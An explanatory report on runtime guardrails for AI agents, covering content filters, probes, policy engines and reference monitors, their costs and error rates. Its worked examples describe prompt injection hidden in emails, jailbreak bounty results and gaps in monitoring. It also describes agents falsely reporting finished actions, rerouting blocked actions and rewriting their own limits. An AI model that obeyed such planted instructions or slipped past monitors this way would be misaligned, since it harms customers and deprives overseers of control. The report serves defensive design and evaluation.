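# Runtime safety controls for deployed AI systems and their place in software architecture

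## What are runtime safety controls, and what would make them a standard layer?

Runtime safety controls are software that monitors, filters, blocks or changes an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while it is in use. They are separate from the model's training, and the industry commonly calls them "guardrails". One control might screen messages to a chatbot for requests about building weapons. Another might stop an automated assistant from paying out more than a fixed sum.

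AI developers also train their models to behave safely and test them before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes safeguards inside the model as a first line of defence and external monitoring and control as a second. According to the report, the second line is widely used and prevents many unintentional harms, but it remains imperfect, especially against attacks designed to defeat it.

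The second line matters more now that AI systems act as well as write. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that they send email, move money and edit files. A mistaken payment causes a loss as soon as it goes through, while wrong text usually does harm only if someone acts on it. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, also says the layer around the model has become more important as systems run longer and call on other software.

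### Models, agents and the software around them

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls and cannot run other software. But it can produce a tool call, a structured request for software to do something, such as "issue refund, order 4471, 40 dollars". A separate program called the harness receives the request, runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text. This repeats until the task ends or the harness stops it. The model and the harness together are called an agent.

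The terms "harness" and "scaffold" are not yet settled. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, separates the harness, which runs the loop, from the scaffold, which holds the model's instructions and tool descriptions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, uses the two words interchangeably. Under either usage, the model never carries out the refund itself. It makes a request, which ordinary software can inspect and reject before any money moves.

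The model provider and the deployer, which builds the model into a product or process, usually share the work. The provider can screen all its customers' traffic for requests such as help with malware, but it does not know a particular shop's refund rules. The shop does, but it typically has no say in how the provider trained the model. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, add cloud platforms and open-source projects to the list of responsible parties, and conclude that no actor can secure an agent alone.

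### Safety work before and after release

During training, a provider changes the model itself. People rate its answers, and the provider adjusts it to give answers more like the highly rated ones. Developers also collect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block, and train the model to resist them. The advantage is that the safeguard is part of the model wherever it is deployed. But developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it, and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

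Testing before release measures what training achieved. An evaluation gives the system a task and grades the result, usually without real users. Agents vary from run to run, which makes the results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Testing can estimate how often an agent will fail, but it cannot stop an individual failure after release.

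Runtime controls work on that particular case. Agents can also drift. An agent that runs for weeks and stores information between sessions may no longer behave as it did when someone approved it, and Casper and Mindermann base their principle of "runtime assurance" on this problem. Srikumar, in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argues that constraints depend on developers predicting failures, and that monitoring is for the failures they cannot predict. But many monitors and filters are themselves trained on examples of known problems, so they are not guaranteed to catch what the constraints miss.

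### Monitoring, filtering and policy enforcement

The three jobs of runtime controls are monitoring, filtering and policy enforcement. A monitor records and assesses behaviour and raises an alert, and some monitors can also block. A filter checks content going into or out of a model and can block or alter it. Many filters rely on a classifier, a trained model that scores content for a given kind of harm or rule violation. Policy enforcement means allowing, refusing or changing a proposed action according to explicit rules before the action takes effect. A policy engine evaluates those rules, and engineers keep it separate from the application it governs.

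Published tools do not always match these headings. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) sort them into behaviour monitoring, content guardrails, access control, and gateways, which are network services that route requests to models or tools so that the requests can be checked and logged. Access control and gateways with policy checks both count as policy enforcement in the sense used here.

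Runtime safety controls are not interchangeable, because each examines different information. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A content filter can detect a social security number in an outgoing email, but not that the agent sent the email after reading confidential deal data from a restricted database, because the email's text may not reveal this. Detecting it requires a record of the agent's earlier steps and a rule about their order.

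A control that finds a problem can log it, alert someone, block what it flagged, or pause and ask a human. It can also redact, removing an address or card number and letting the rest through. Or it can use a fallback, sending the flagged request to a less capable model so that the user still gets an answer. Some vendors instead use "fallback" to mean what happens when the control itself breaks.

Researchers have been refining these options for agents. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a check intercepts each proposed tool call and either passes it, blocks it, or returns corrective feedback so the agent can try again. If the agent runs out of retries, the check blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) criticizes earlier systems that give only a yes-or-no verdict, because they can handle cases they cannot resolve only by escalating them to the user.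 It proposes three verdicts instead (execute, ask or refuse), so that doubtful requests are treated differently from forbidden ones.

Human approval suits rare, consequential actions far better than routine ones, because people are slow and tend to trust automated systems more than they should. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that some other mechanism also has to decide when to ask a person. Even so, asking a human sounds like the safest option, and deployers often treat it as a catch-all.

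### A refund request, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can read the support inbox, look up orders and issue refunds. Someone emails to say that a 40-dollar kettle arrived broken. Below the complaint, in white text on a white background, the sender has added instructions for the agent to refund 900 dollars and reply with the delivery address for a different order. This is prompt injection, the use of instructions hidden in material a model reads to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator.

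The harness fetches the email, and an input filter can scan it before the text reaches the model. Whether the filter runs depends on how developers have set up the system. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. If one agent sorts the mail and passes it to a second that opens attachments, the second gets no such check. Developers can cover this case by adding a check to the mail-reading tool itself, since OpenAI's tool guardrails can run before and after every use of a tool.

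If the filter misses the white text and the model requests the record of the other order, a policy rule can still block the request by limiting the agent to orders that belong to the verified sender. The rule checks the order number against the sender's account, so it works even if the hidden instruction goes undetected, and the stranger's address never reaches the model.

Next, the model proposes a refund of 900 dollars. Anthropic outlines a pre-release test for this kind of agent, which requires it to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 dollars and send a confirmation. In a test, a grader marks the run as failed after the refund has been issued. The shop can make the same limit a runtime rule, so that the harness blocks the payment before any money moves. The rule should also check what the customer paid, because a cap alone would allow a 95-dollar refund for a 40-dollar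 kettle.

The shop may want a person to decide on larger sums. OpenAI's example concerns order cancellations, but the same procedure works here. Instead of executing the tool, the run records a request for approval and returns a saved state. A staff member approves or rejects the request, perhaps hours later, and the run resumes from where it stopped.

The agent then drafts its reply. If the shop forgot the lookup rule and the draft includes the stranger's address, an output filter can redact it. The draft may also make false claims. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A monitor that compares the reply with the payment system can catch a claim about a refund that was never issued.

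The same person could send thirty emails from thirty accounts, each about a plausible 40-dollar kettle, and no single check on this email would reveal it because each refund passes every rule. Only a monitor that counts refunds across the day, for instance by payment card, could detect the pattern. All of these controls also assume that the agent can reach the payment system only through the checked route, and whether that is true depends on where in the software the controls sit.

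### When the controls go wrong

A false positive is a harmless item flagged as a violation. For example, an injection filter might block a customer who pastes a scam message into her email to ask whether the shop sent it. A false negative is a violation let through, like the white text above. Classifiers typically return a score, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. *What Is a Guardrail in AI?*, Bhavsar's explainer from the monitoring-software vendor Splunk, suggests blocking messages that score above 80% for prompt injection and flagging those between 50% and 80%. Lowering the blocking threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more honest customers. Bhavsar also notes that a false positive at runtime blocks a user, whereas in an offline evaluation it only adds noise to a report.

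Explicit rules err too, if more predictably. A 100-dollar cap will refuse the customer whose 140-dollar coffee machine really did arrive in pieces.

The control itself can also break down, because a server times out or someone mistypes a setting. A control that fails open then lets traffic pass, while one that fails closed stops it. A deployer could easily overlook this choice, as the documentation for OpenAI's Guardrails library shows. By default, if a check cannot run (the example given is an invalid model name), the application gets the same result as for a clean message and continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe", though the usual term is failing open. A strict mode raises an error instead.

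The right setting depends on what the check does. Bhavsar would have safety-critical checks fail closed and allows checks on tone or formatting to fail open. The shop should therefore keep answering mail if its politeness filter breaks, but hold refunds if its refund check breaks, even if customers get angry about the wait. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises failing closed when review times out.

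### Seeing and stopping

Observability tools record logs, measurements and traces so that engineers can see what a running system did, whereas enforcement changes its behavior. Red Hat, an enterprise software company, lists the two as separate parts of an AI architecture and recommends connecting them so that the logs include every rejected prompt and filtered output. Deployers need these records to tell whether a filter is blocking attackers or legitimate customers.

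Enforcement and observability differ mainly in timing. A log that shows the 900-dollar refund at midnight helps the shop investigate and perhaps recover the money, but a rule applied at the tool call would have kept the money in the account. Enforcement decisions must be made before the action, with whatever information is available then, and the checks delay every legitimate request they examine, while observability can wait for the pattern of thirty kettles to emerge. Casper and Mindermann add that monitoring of either kind must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

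### Five marks of a standard layer

A standard layer is a component that most production systems include by default. It has known interfaces and an owner, and outsiders expect it to be present. The following five criteria give a more definite way to judge whether runtime safety controls have become a standard layer. They were developed for this report and do not come from a standards body.

1. The control is present by default. A deployer who takes no special step still gets it. OpenAI's documentation supplies a counterexample: Codex, its coding agent, has an automatic reviewer, but applications that other developers build with OpenAI's programming interface and agent toolkit do not automatically inherit it.

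2. Deployers reach it through common interfaces. A shop can replace one vendor's filter with another's without rewriting its agent, and any monitor can read the agent's records. Partnership on AI, which brings organisations together to work on responsible AI, has found that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records enterprises need for monitoring.

3. Someone owns it and has a budget for it. That means a team that sets the thresholds, pays for the computing and answers the call when a check fails closed on a holiday weekend. Bhavsar divides the work among data engineers, security staff and product teams, which is sensible but could leave nobody in charge of the whole.

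4. Outsiders test it. A vendor's own claim about what its product catches is weak evidence. Toyoda and colleagues offer one way to check a narrower claim, about which actions a control inspects at all: they compare the control's records with what the operating system observed. Their standard workload covers only four of the 15 routes they identify by which an agent can act, so the method is a start.

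5. Auditors or regulators expect it, so that a deployer without it has some explaining to do. This mark is worth little without the fourth, because an auditor who asks only whether a filter exists gives nobody a reason to find out whether it works. The wording of the expectation matters as well. Casper and Mindermann cite Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which people must be able to interrupt a high-risk system, for example with a stop button. A deployer could satisfy that particular requirement without installing a single content filter.

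## How well do input and output filters work, and what do they cost?

Input and output filters range from simple lists of patterns to full language models, so their costs differ enormously. Two numbers describe how often a filter errs: recall, the share of real violations it catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags.

### Four kinds of filter

Pattern rules are the simplest kind of filter. A developer specifies a pattern, such as sixteen digits in a row for a card number, and software searches every message for it. The search is almost instant, and anyone can read the rule to see why it fired. Pattern rules work well for things with a fixed format but badly for things that depend on context. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 security patterns on records of AI coding agents at work. In half of these runs, the agent did something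 it had no authority to do, such as sending out secret data. The patterns caught 86.1% of the bad runs but also flagged 77.8% of the clean ones. On average they fired five steps before anything had gone wrong, probably because many of the commands an attacker would use are also routine in engineering work.

Small classifiers learn from messages that people or a larger model have labelled as harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores fit the labels. Many current designs process the whole message in a single pass and return a probability that it is harmful. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) puts their typical delay at 35 to 50 milliseconds.

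These classifiers can still flag harmless text because it contains alarming words. Chen tested a small model on 238 legitimate legal questions, such as whether posting certain slogans would break a particular law, and it flagged 85 of them (35.71%). After training on similar questions, it flagged one. That training also lowered its accuracy on a general safety test from 60.33% to 56.81%, and Chen had to mix general examples back into the training to recover the loss.

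A large language model can also judge content against a written policy supplied by the developer. Several companies and research groups publish models trained for this job, and *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the main ones. Meta's Llama Guard sorts prompts and replies into categories of harm, and its fourth version also accepts images. WildGuard labels both the prompt and the reply, and reports whether the reply was a refusal. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for cases between safe and unsafe. PolyGuard covers 17 languages. YuFeng-XGuard writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

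Judges handle context much better than patterns do. Felicia and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, a low-cost general model from OpenAI, with a safety prompt on the same coding runs. It caught 95.4% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. But judges are slow, because most produce their verdict as text, one piece at a time. Chen puts the usual delay at 200 to 600 milliseconds.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input numbers the served model has already computed, so it avoids running a second model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of these numbers, called activations, which carry information about what the text means. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates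 that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet cannot attach one, as Chen points out. A probe also cannot screen a message before the model starts to process it. According to Lin and colleagues, switching to a new model requires training a new probe, even within the same model family.

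### Training a filter from a written constitution

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example of filters built for a commercial product. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Universal jailbreaks matter there because a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps, and a jailbreak that works on only one question does not provide that.

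The developers build the classifiers' training data from a "constitution", a document that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language, such as explaining high-school chemistry (permitted) and purifying restricted chemicals (restricted). A language model without the usual training to refuse writes questions and answers for every category, and another model removes any accidental refusals. The developers then use software to translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model to invent new attacks. They add a large pool of harmless material and train the classifiers on the whole collection. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate the data again, which is quicker than gathering examples by hand.

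The 2025 system used one classifier to score the user's prompt and another to score the reply. At every token, the second classifier estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, and it cut the reply off if the score passed a threshold. Scoring during generation matters because chat products show the reply as the model writes it, so a check on the finished text would come after the user had read it.

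Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its filter and offered up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report initially looked like a full success. The classifier had correctly flagged the content, but a mistake in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user.

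The best-known overhead figures come from a later version of the system than the one tested in the bounty programme. The bounty version refused substantially more often, so Sharma and colleagues trained improved classifiers on a smaller model. These increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In tests with automated attacks, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, compared with 14% without classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, so their results do not apply to the one with 23.7% overhead. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a later summary for general readers, reports that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

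### Judging the reply together with its prompt

Further attacks on the 2025 design exposed a weakness in scoring prompts and replies separately. A reply such as "Add the second one slowly and keep it cold" could come from a mayonnaise recipe or from instructions for something dangerous, and a classifier can't tell which without seeing the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the reply together with the prompt as the reply is generated.

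The researchers counted serious vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. The new classifier cost about 50% more than the system it replaced because it ran a larger model over the replies.

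To bring the cost down, the researchers put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. It can afford to be oversensitive, because a flag at this stage leads to a second look and not to a refusal. The average cost per exchange is

c1 + p × c2

where c1 is the cost of the screen, c2 the cost of the larger classifier, and p the share of exchanges that the screen passes on. In the paper's first version of this cascade, the screen cost about a third as much as the larger classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If c2 is 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The screen accounts for 77% of that, so the obvious next step was a cheaper screen.

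The production system uses a probe, which makes c1 almost zero, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The average falls to roughly 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure, consistent with the paper's eightfold saving. For exchanges that reach the larger classifier, the final score is a weighted average of its score and the probe's.

Cunningham and colleagues give the following figures for their four systems.

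| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier (production) | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

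The paper's headline 40-fold cut in compute compares the production system with the paper's own exchange classifier (3.5 against 150), which used the most compute of the four systems. Compared with the older design, the 
reduction is about 29-fold. Screening accounts for only part of the reduction, because the updated larger classifier alone, with more efficient software around it, used a third of the exchange classifier's compute. If the older design still added about 23.7% to the model's compute, the production system would add a little under 1%. This is a rough estimate because the two papers built their classifiers on different models.

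For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran the production system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. The paper compares this refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but the paper's rebuilt version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so the like-for-like gain is much smaller. The 0.05% also includes justified refusals.

Human attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. This is good evidence that a casual attacker would fail, but weaker evidence that the production system is safer than its predecessors. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced only about four vulnerabilities,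 so the difference could be partly luck. Anthropic also ran these tests itself, and they covered only weapons-related questions, so they did not measure how well a similar filter would catch fraud or harassment.

### When does a cheap filter save money?

Lin and colleagues compared the cost of several filters on the same hardware under full load. Adding a second large guard model raised the serving cost to as much as 2.7 times the unguarded level. Their own filter, PGuard, uses the served model's activations and raised the serving cost by 3.6% for text and 1.9% for text with images. PGuard returns scores for 29 risk categories as the reply appears, and the application determines how they are used.

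Much of the gap between the 2.7 figure and Anthropic's 23.7% probably comes from the size of the guard relative to the model it protects. A guard with 8 billion parameters nearly doubles the total parameter count when added to a 9-billion-parameter model, but adds proportionally little to a model many times larger.

PGuard's speed did not reduce its average accuracy. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct and reaches 1 for a perfect filter. PGuard scored 0.848 on text, and Qwen3Guard's standard version scored 0.840. But PGuard flagged 13.71% of harmless prompts that look suspicious, compared with 10.29% for Qwen3Guard and 3.97% for YuFeng-XGuard. A deployer whose customers ask many odd but innocent questions, such as a pharmacy or a pest-control firm, might reasonably choose a slower filter.

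Large providers now commonly put a cheap screen in front of a better filter. OpenAI's safeguards for biology start with a fast classifier that only checks whether the content is about biology, as Cunningham and colleagues describe. Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models pass on less than 10% of traffic, according to Lin and colleagues. The arrangement saves money only if c1 is less than (1 − p) × c2, where c1 and c2 are the costs per request of the screen and the better filter, and p is the share of traffic the screen passes on.

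Adding a screen in front of a model can slow responses even when the screen settles most queries. In Chen's system, a screen on an ordinary processor settled 94.6% of the test queries and passed the other 5.4% to a model on a specialised AI chip. The average query took 41.63 milliseconds, compared with 21.77 milliseconds when the model on the chip handled queries alone, because the screen took nearly 39 milliseconds. The cascade freed the chip for other work, but users waited about twice as long.

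A cascade also misses whatever its screen misses. In a test with jailbreak prompts, Lin and colleagues had YuFeng-XGuard review everything that PGuard flagged. The share of flags that were correct rose from 95.16% to 98.33%, but recall did not change, because the reviewer never received the cases that PGuard had missed. On ordinary requests, PGuard flagged 0.215% of replies, and the system blocked only 0.056% after review.

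Results are worse when the screen can flag a run itself as well as pass it to the model judge. Felicia and colleagues built a hybrid in which their 847 patterns decided every case where they gave a confident result, and the model judge handled the rest. The hybrid flagged 44.4% of clean runs, compared with 5.6% for the judge alone, and its recall of 75.9% was lower than the judge's.

### How many alerts are right?

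Someone who receives an alert wants to know whether to believe it. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends on how common violations are as well as on the filter:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here r is recall, f is the false positive rate, and b is the base rate, the share of all items that are violations. The fraction divides correct alerts by all alerts.

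Felicia and colleagues calculate what share of alerts are correct for their model judge, which has a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. They assume that 8.1% of runs contain a violation, as in their larger test set. Correct alerts then make up 0.954 × 0.081 = 0.077 of all runs, and false alarms make up 0.056 × 0.919 = 0.051, so about 60% of alerts are correct. For the pattern rules, 9% of alerts are correct.

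Most deployers would hope for a violation rate far below 8.1%. If one run in 1,000 is bad, then 100,000 runs include 100 violations, and the judge catches about 95 of them. It also flags about 5,600 of the 99,900 clean runs. Only 1.7% of its alerts are right, so reviewers have to read nearly sixty alerts to find one real violation. On a test set that is half violations, the same judge would have a precision of about 94%. This is one reason a vendor's accuracy figure is of little use to a buyer without the share of violations in the test set.

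At low base rates, the false positive rate matters much more than the last few points of recall. Felicia and colleagues also tried o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which caught only 88% of the bad runs but flagged 0.9% of the clean ones. If one run in 1,000 were a violation, about 9% of its alerts would be right, five times the share for the judge with higher recall. For half of all alerts to be right at that base rate, a filter with 95% recall would need a false positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic set its classifiers' thresholds at about that level in its tests, where they refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

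A second filter helps because it starts from a higher base rate. Of the runs the judge flags, 1.7% are violations, which is seventeen times the original rate. If o4-mini reviewed those runs and its errors were independent of the first judge's, about 63% of the runs it also flagged would be violations. In practice, two language models tend to make mistakes on some of the same cases, so the gain would be smaller.

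These figures all rest on a fairly small test. The 5.6% comes from six flagged runs out of 108 clean ones, and the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 12%. That uncertainty alone would put the 60% between about 40% and 75%. A language model generated the runs, and they cover only coding agents, so a filter for customer chats could have quite different error rates. The effect of the base rate, however, applies to any filter.

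### The limit on misses and false blocks

Ray proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that there is a limit to how much a better design can improve the trade-off between catching more violations and blocking fewer harmless requests if it uses the same information.

The argument starts from a fixed set of evidence that the filter can examine before it decides, such as the text of a reply. For each miss rate the deployer will accept, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks. The rule that achieves it divides the probability of seeing this evidence if the item were a violation by the probability of seeing it if the item were harmless, and blocks the item when the ratio is high enough. As Ray acknowledges, statisticians have known this result for a single yes-or-no decision since Neyman and Pearson. No other rule, combination of filters or surrounding software can therefore do better with the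 same evidence.

More evidence can lower the limit, but Ray adds that it does so only if the extra information helps separate violations from harmless items at the deployer's operating point. The exchange classifier's results are consistent with this. It evaluates each reply together with its prompt, which provides more information than the reply alone, and attackers found fewer ways past it.

Probes read a model's activations, which the model computes from the text, so in Ray's sense the activations contain nothing that the text does not. Yet Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and that their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because real filters fall well short of the theoretical limit and combining them can bring them closer to it.

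The proof also assumes that blocking has no effect on what comes next, which is often untrue of agents. If a filter blocks an agent's email, the agent may try to send the same information another way, and error rates measured on old recordings may no longer apply. Rules on tool calls have the same problem. Ray also shows that a threshold tuned on ordinary traffic loses its guarantee when someone deliberately changes what the filter examines.

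Even the best possible filter would leave the deployer to choose between blocking more harmless requests and letting more harmful ones through. For questions about nerve agents, most people would accept blocking a good number of chemistry students with legitimate questions. The kettle shop probably shouldn't filter its complaints inbox as strictly.

### Comparing filters on the same tests

Lin and colleagues ran five open filters and several versions of PGuard on the same public test sets. The table shows their average results for text. "Suspicious but harmless" refers to prompts that researchers wrote to provoke false alarms.

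| Filter | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies | Suspicious but harmless prompts flagged | WildChat prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (standard) | 0.814 | 0.866 | 10.29% | 13.02% |
| Qwen3Guard (streaming) | 0.834 | 0.830 | 7.48% | 9.95% |
| WildGuard | 0.810 | 0.816 | 4.86% | 5.47% |
| PolyGuard | 0.829 | 0.769 | 6.27% | 14.98% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.833 | 0.881 | 3.97% | 10.32% |
| PGuard (recurrent version) | 0.836 | 0.860 | 13.71% | 7.04% |

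The filters' accuracy scores on prompts are too close to give much reason to choose one over another, but their false alarm rates differ much more. WildGuard has the lowest F1 on prompts but flags the fewest WildChat conversations, while YuFeng-XGuard has the best score on replies and flags nearly twice as many. Lin and colleagues treat the WildChat prompts as harmless. If some of these real conversations deserved a flag, the true false alarm rates would be lower.

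Scores also vary widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. PolyGuard scored 0.983 on one set of replies and 0.349 on another. Qwen3Guard's standard version scored 0.951 on one set of biology questions and 0.085 on another. This may be partly because the people who build test sets disagree about what counts as harmful. For example, a textbook question about a virus can violate one policy but be allowed under another. A deployer would learn more from testing filters on a few hundred of its own messages, labelled under its own rules, than from any of these averages.

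Alibaba develops both PGuard and Qwen3Guard, so this comparison is not independent. The researchers tuned PGuard's thresholds on separate validation data but ran Qwen3Guard in a strict mode that counts "controversial" content as unsafe, which produces more false alarms. The table is still useful for comparing the other filters, since Alibaba has less of a stake in whether WildGuard beats PolyGuard.

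Results on fixed test sets also overstate how well a filter protects against attackers who adapt to it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this about their own jailbreak results. Even results from live testing depend on who attacks and how hard they try. When Anthropic offered bounties for breaking its first two-stage cascade, no participant found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all the target questions in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

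## How can software enforce rules on what an AI agent does?

Software can often check exactly whether an agent's action breaks a rule, whereas a content filter has to estimate whether text is harmful. When an agent calls a tool to issue a refund, the call includes arguments such as an order number and an amount. Ordinary software can check whether a refund of 900 exceeds a limit of 100 without interpreting any language. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts its controls at the tool call for this reason, and because an agent affects the outside world only through its tools.

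Many actions cannot be undone, so the check has to finish before the call runs. But the call alone may not show whether the action is acceptable. Shi and colleagues point out that sending an email is legitimate when the user asked for an update to go to Alice, but suspicious when the user only wanted a summary of unread mail. Much of the research on rules for agents is about giving the rule enough of this context.

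### The reference monitor

The usual model for such a check comes from computer security. In 1972, James Anderson described the "reference monitor" in a report for the US Air Force. It sits between programs and the files or devices they use, and it allows or denies each access. Anderson set three requirements: the system must invoke the monitor for every access, the monitor must be tamperproof, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

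Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built FORGE, a reference monitor for agents, which they describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). FORGE guarantees compliance with its rules only if it intercepts every relevant action. If an agent's own code opens a raw network connection, FORGE does not intercept it, so the guarantee depends on where FORGE is placed in the system. The guarantee also excludes any policy that lets the agent change the policy itself or interfere with the monitor's process, because a coding agent that can edit every file on a machine, for example, could rewrite its own limits.

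The clearest advantage of explicit rules over models is that they are easier to verify. Engineers can read a short rule and test the engine that evaluates it. Amazon's policy language, Cedar, has a formally verified evaluation algorithm. Nobody can verify a language model with billions of parameters in this way, so a model that judges tool calls is poorly suited to be a reference monitor, though it may be a good filter.

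A verified engine can still make the wrong decision if it receives incorrect facts. For example, if the payment system reports yesterday's refund total, the engine will apply the cap to an outdated total. Palumbo and colleagues therefore make accurate observation a separate condition of their guarantee.

### How does the software reach a decision?

Suppose the agent proposes to refund 40 dollars for the kettle. The harness suspends the call and passes it to the monitor, which gathers the facts needed to apply the policy. In FORGE, these are the call's arguments, the identity and roles of whoever the agent is acting for, and the earlier events that could have influenced the call. FORGE gets the identity from validated credentials, so it doesn't have to rely on what the agent claims. It also waits until its record of earlier events is up to date, because otherwise it could miss that the agent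 had just opened a suspicious email.

The policy engine then evaluates the rules. If one rule permits the refund and another forbids it, FORGE blocks it. If no rule applies, FORGE applies the deployer's default. Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, blocks any call that no rule permits. This is safer when someone adds a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, but the tool will not work until a rule permits it.

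The monitor then allows the call, refuses it with a reason, rewrites it or escalates it to a person. A rewrite can be small. For example, FORGE can add a password to an approved web request, so the agent never needs to hold the password. When several checks disagree, the system needs a way to combine their verdicts. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest verdict, so a block overrides a request for confirmation, which in turn overrides advice to reconsider.

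Finally, the monitor records the decision. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a design in which each record includes the proposed action, the model's justification, the verdict and the action that ran. Each record also contains a hash of the previous record, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If someone later alters a record, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

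### A daily refund cap

To stop repeated small claims, which a cap on each refund lets through, the shop can add a daily limit with a rule like this one:

```
rule   daily_refund_cap
when   the agent calls refund(order, amount)
let    card  = the card that paid for the order, from the shop's records
       total = refunds already made to that card today
if     total + amount > 100 dollars
then   refuse, and return the amount still available today
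else   allow, and add amount to total
```

Three calls for the same card on the same day would go as follows.

| Call | Refund requested | Total before the call | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $0 | $40 | Allow |
| 2 | $55 | $40 | $95 | Allow |
| 3 | $10 | $95 | $105 | Refuse |

The total stays at 95 dollars after the third call, so a request for 5 dollars would still pass. A limit of 100 dollars per refund would have allowed all three calls. The daily cap also limits the thirty-kettle fraud if all the refunds go to one card, because only the first two pass. If the fraudster has thirty cards, all thirty refunds still pass.

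The rule uses the card in the shop's records because a manipulated agent could supply a different one. The date needs a trusted source for the same reason, and Ray's version of this rule in *What Can Be Enforced?* relies on a trusted clock. The software also has to check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, it could check two 60-dollar refunds that arrive at the same moment against a total of zero and approve both.

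### What can the rules refer to?

The simplest policy languages evaluate one call at a time. Cedar and Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, were in use before agents became common, and they mostly base decisions on the requester's identity, the requester's groups and the resource requested. Either could enforce the refund cap, but the shop's software would have to calculate the running total and supply it with each request.

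Progent adapts per-call rules to agents. Each rule specifies a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, which include posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account. One recent message contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The policy allows the agent to read recent mail and to post to the user on Slack, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the forwarding and the agent still posts the summary.

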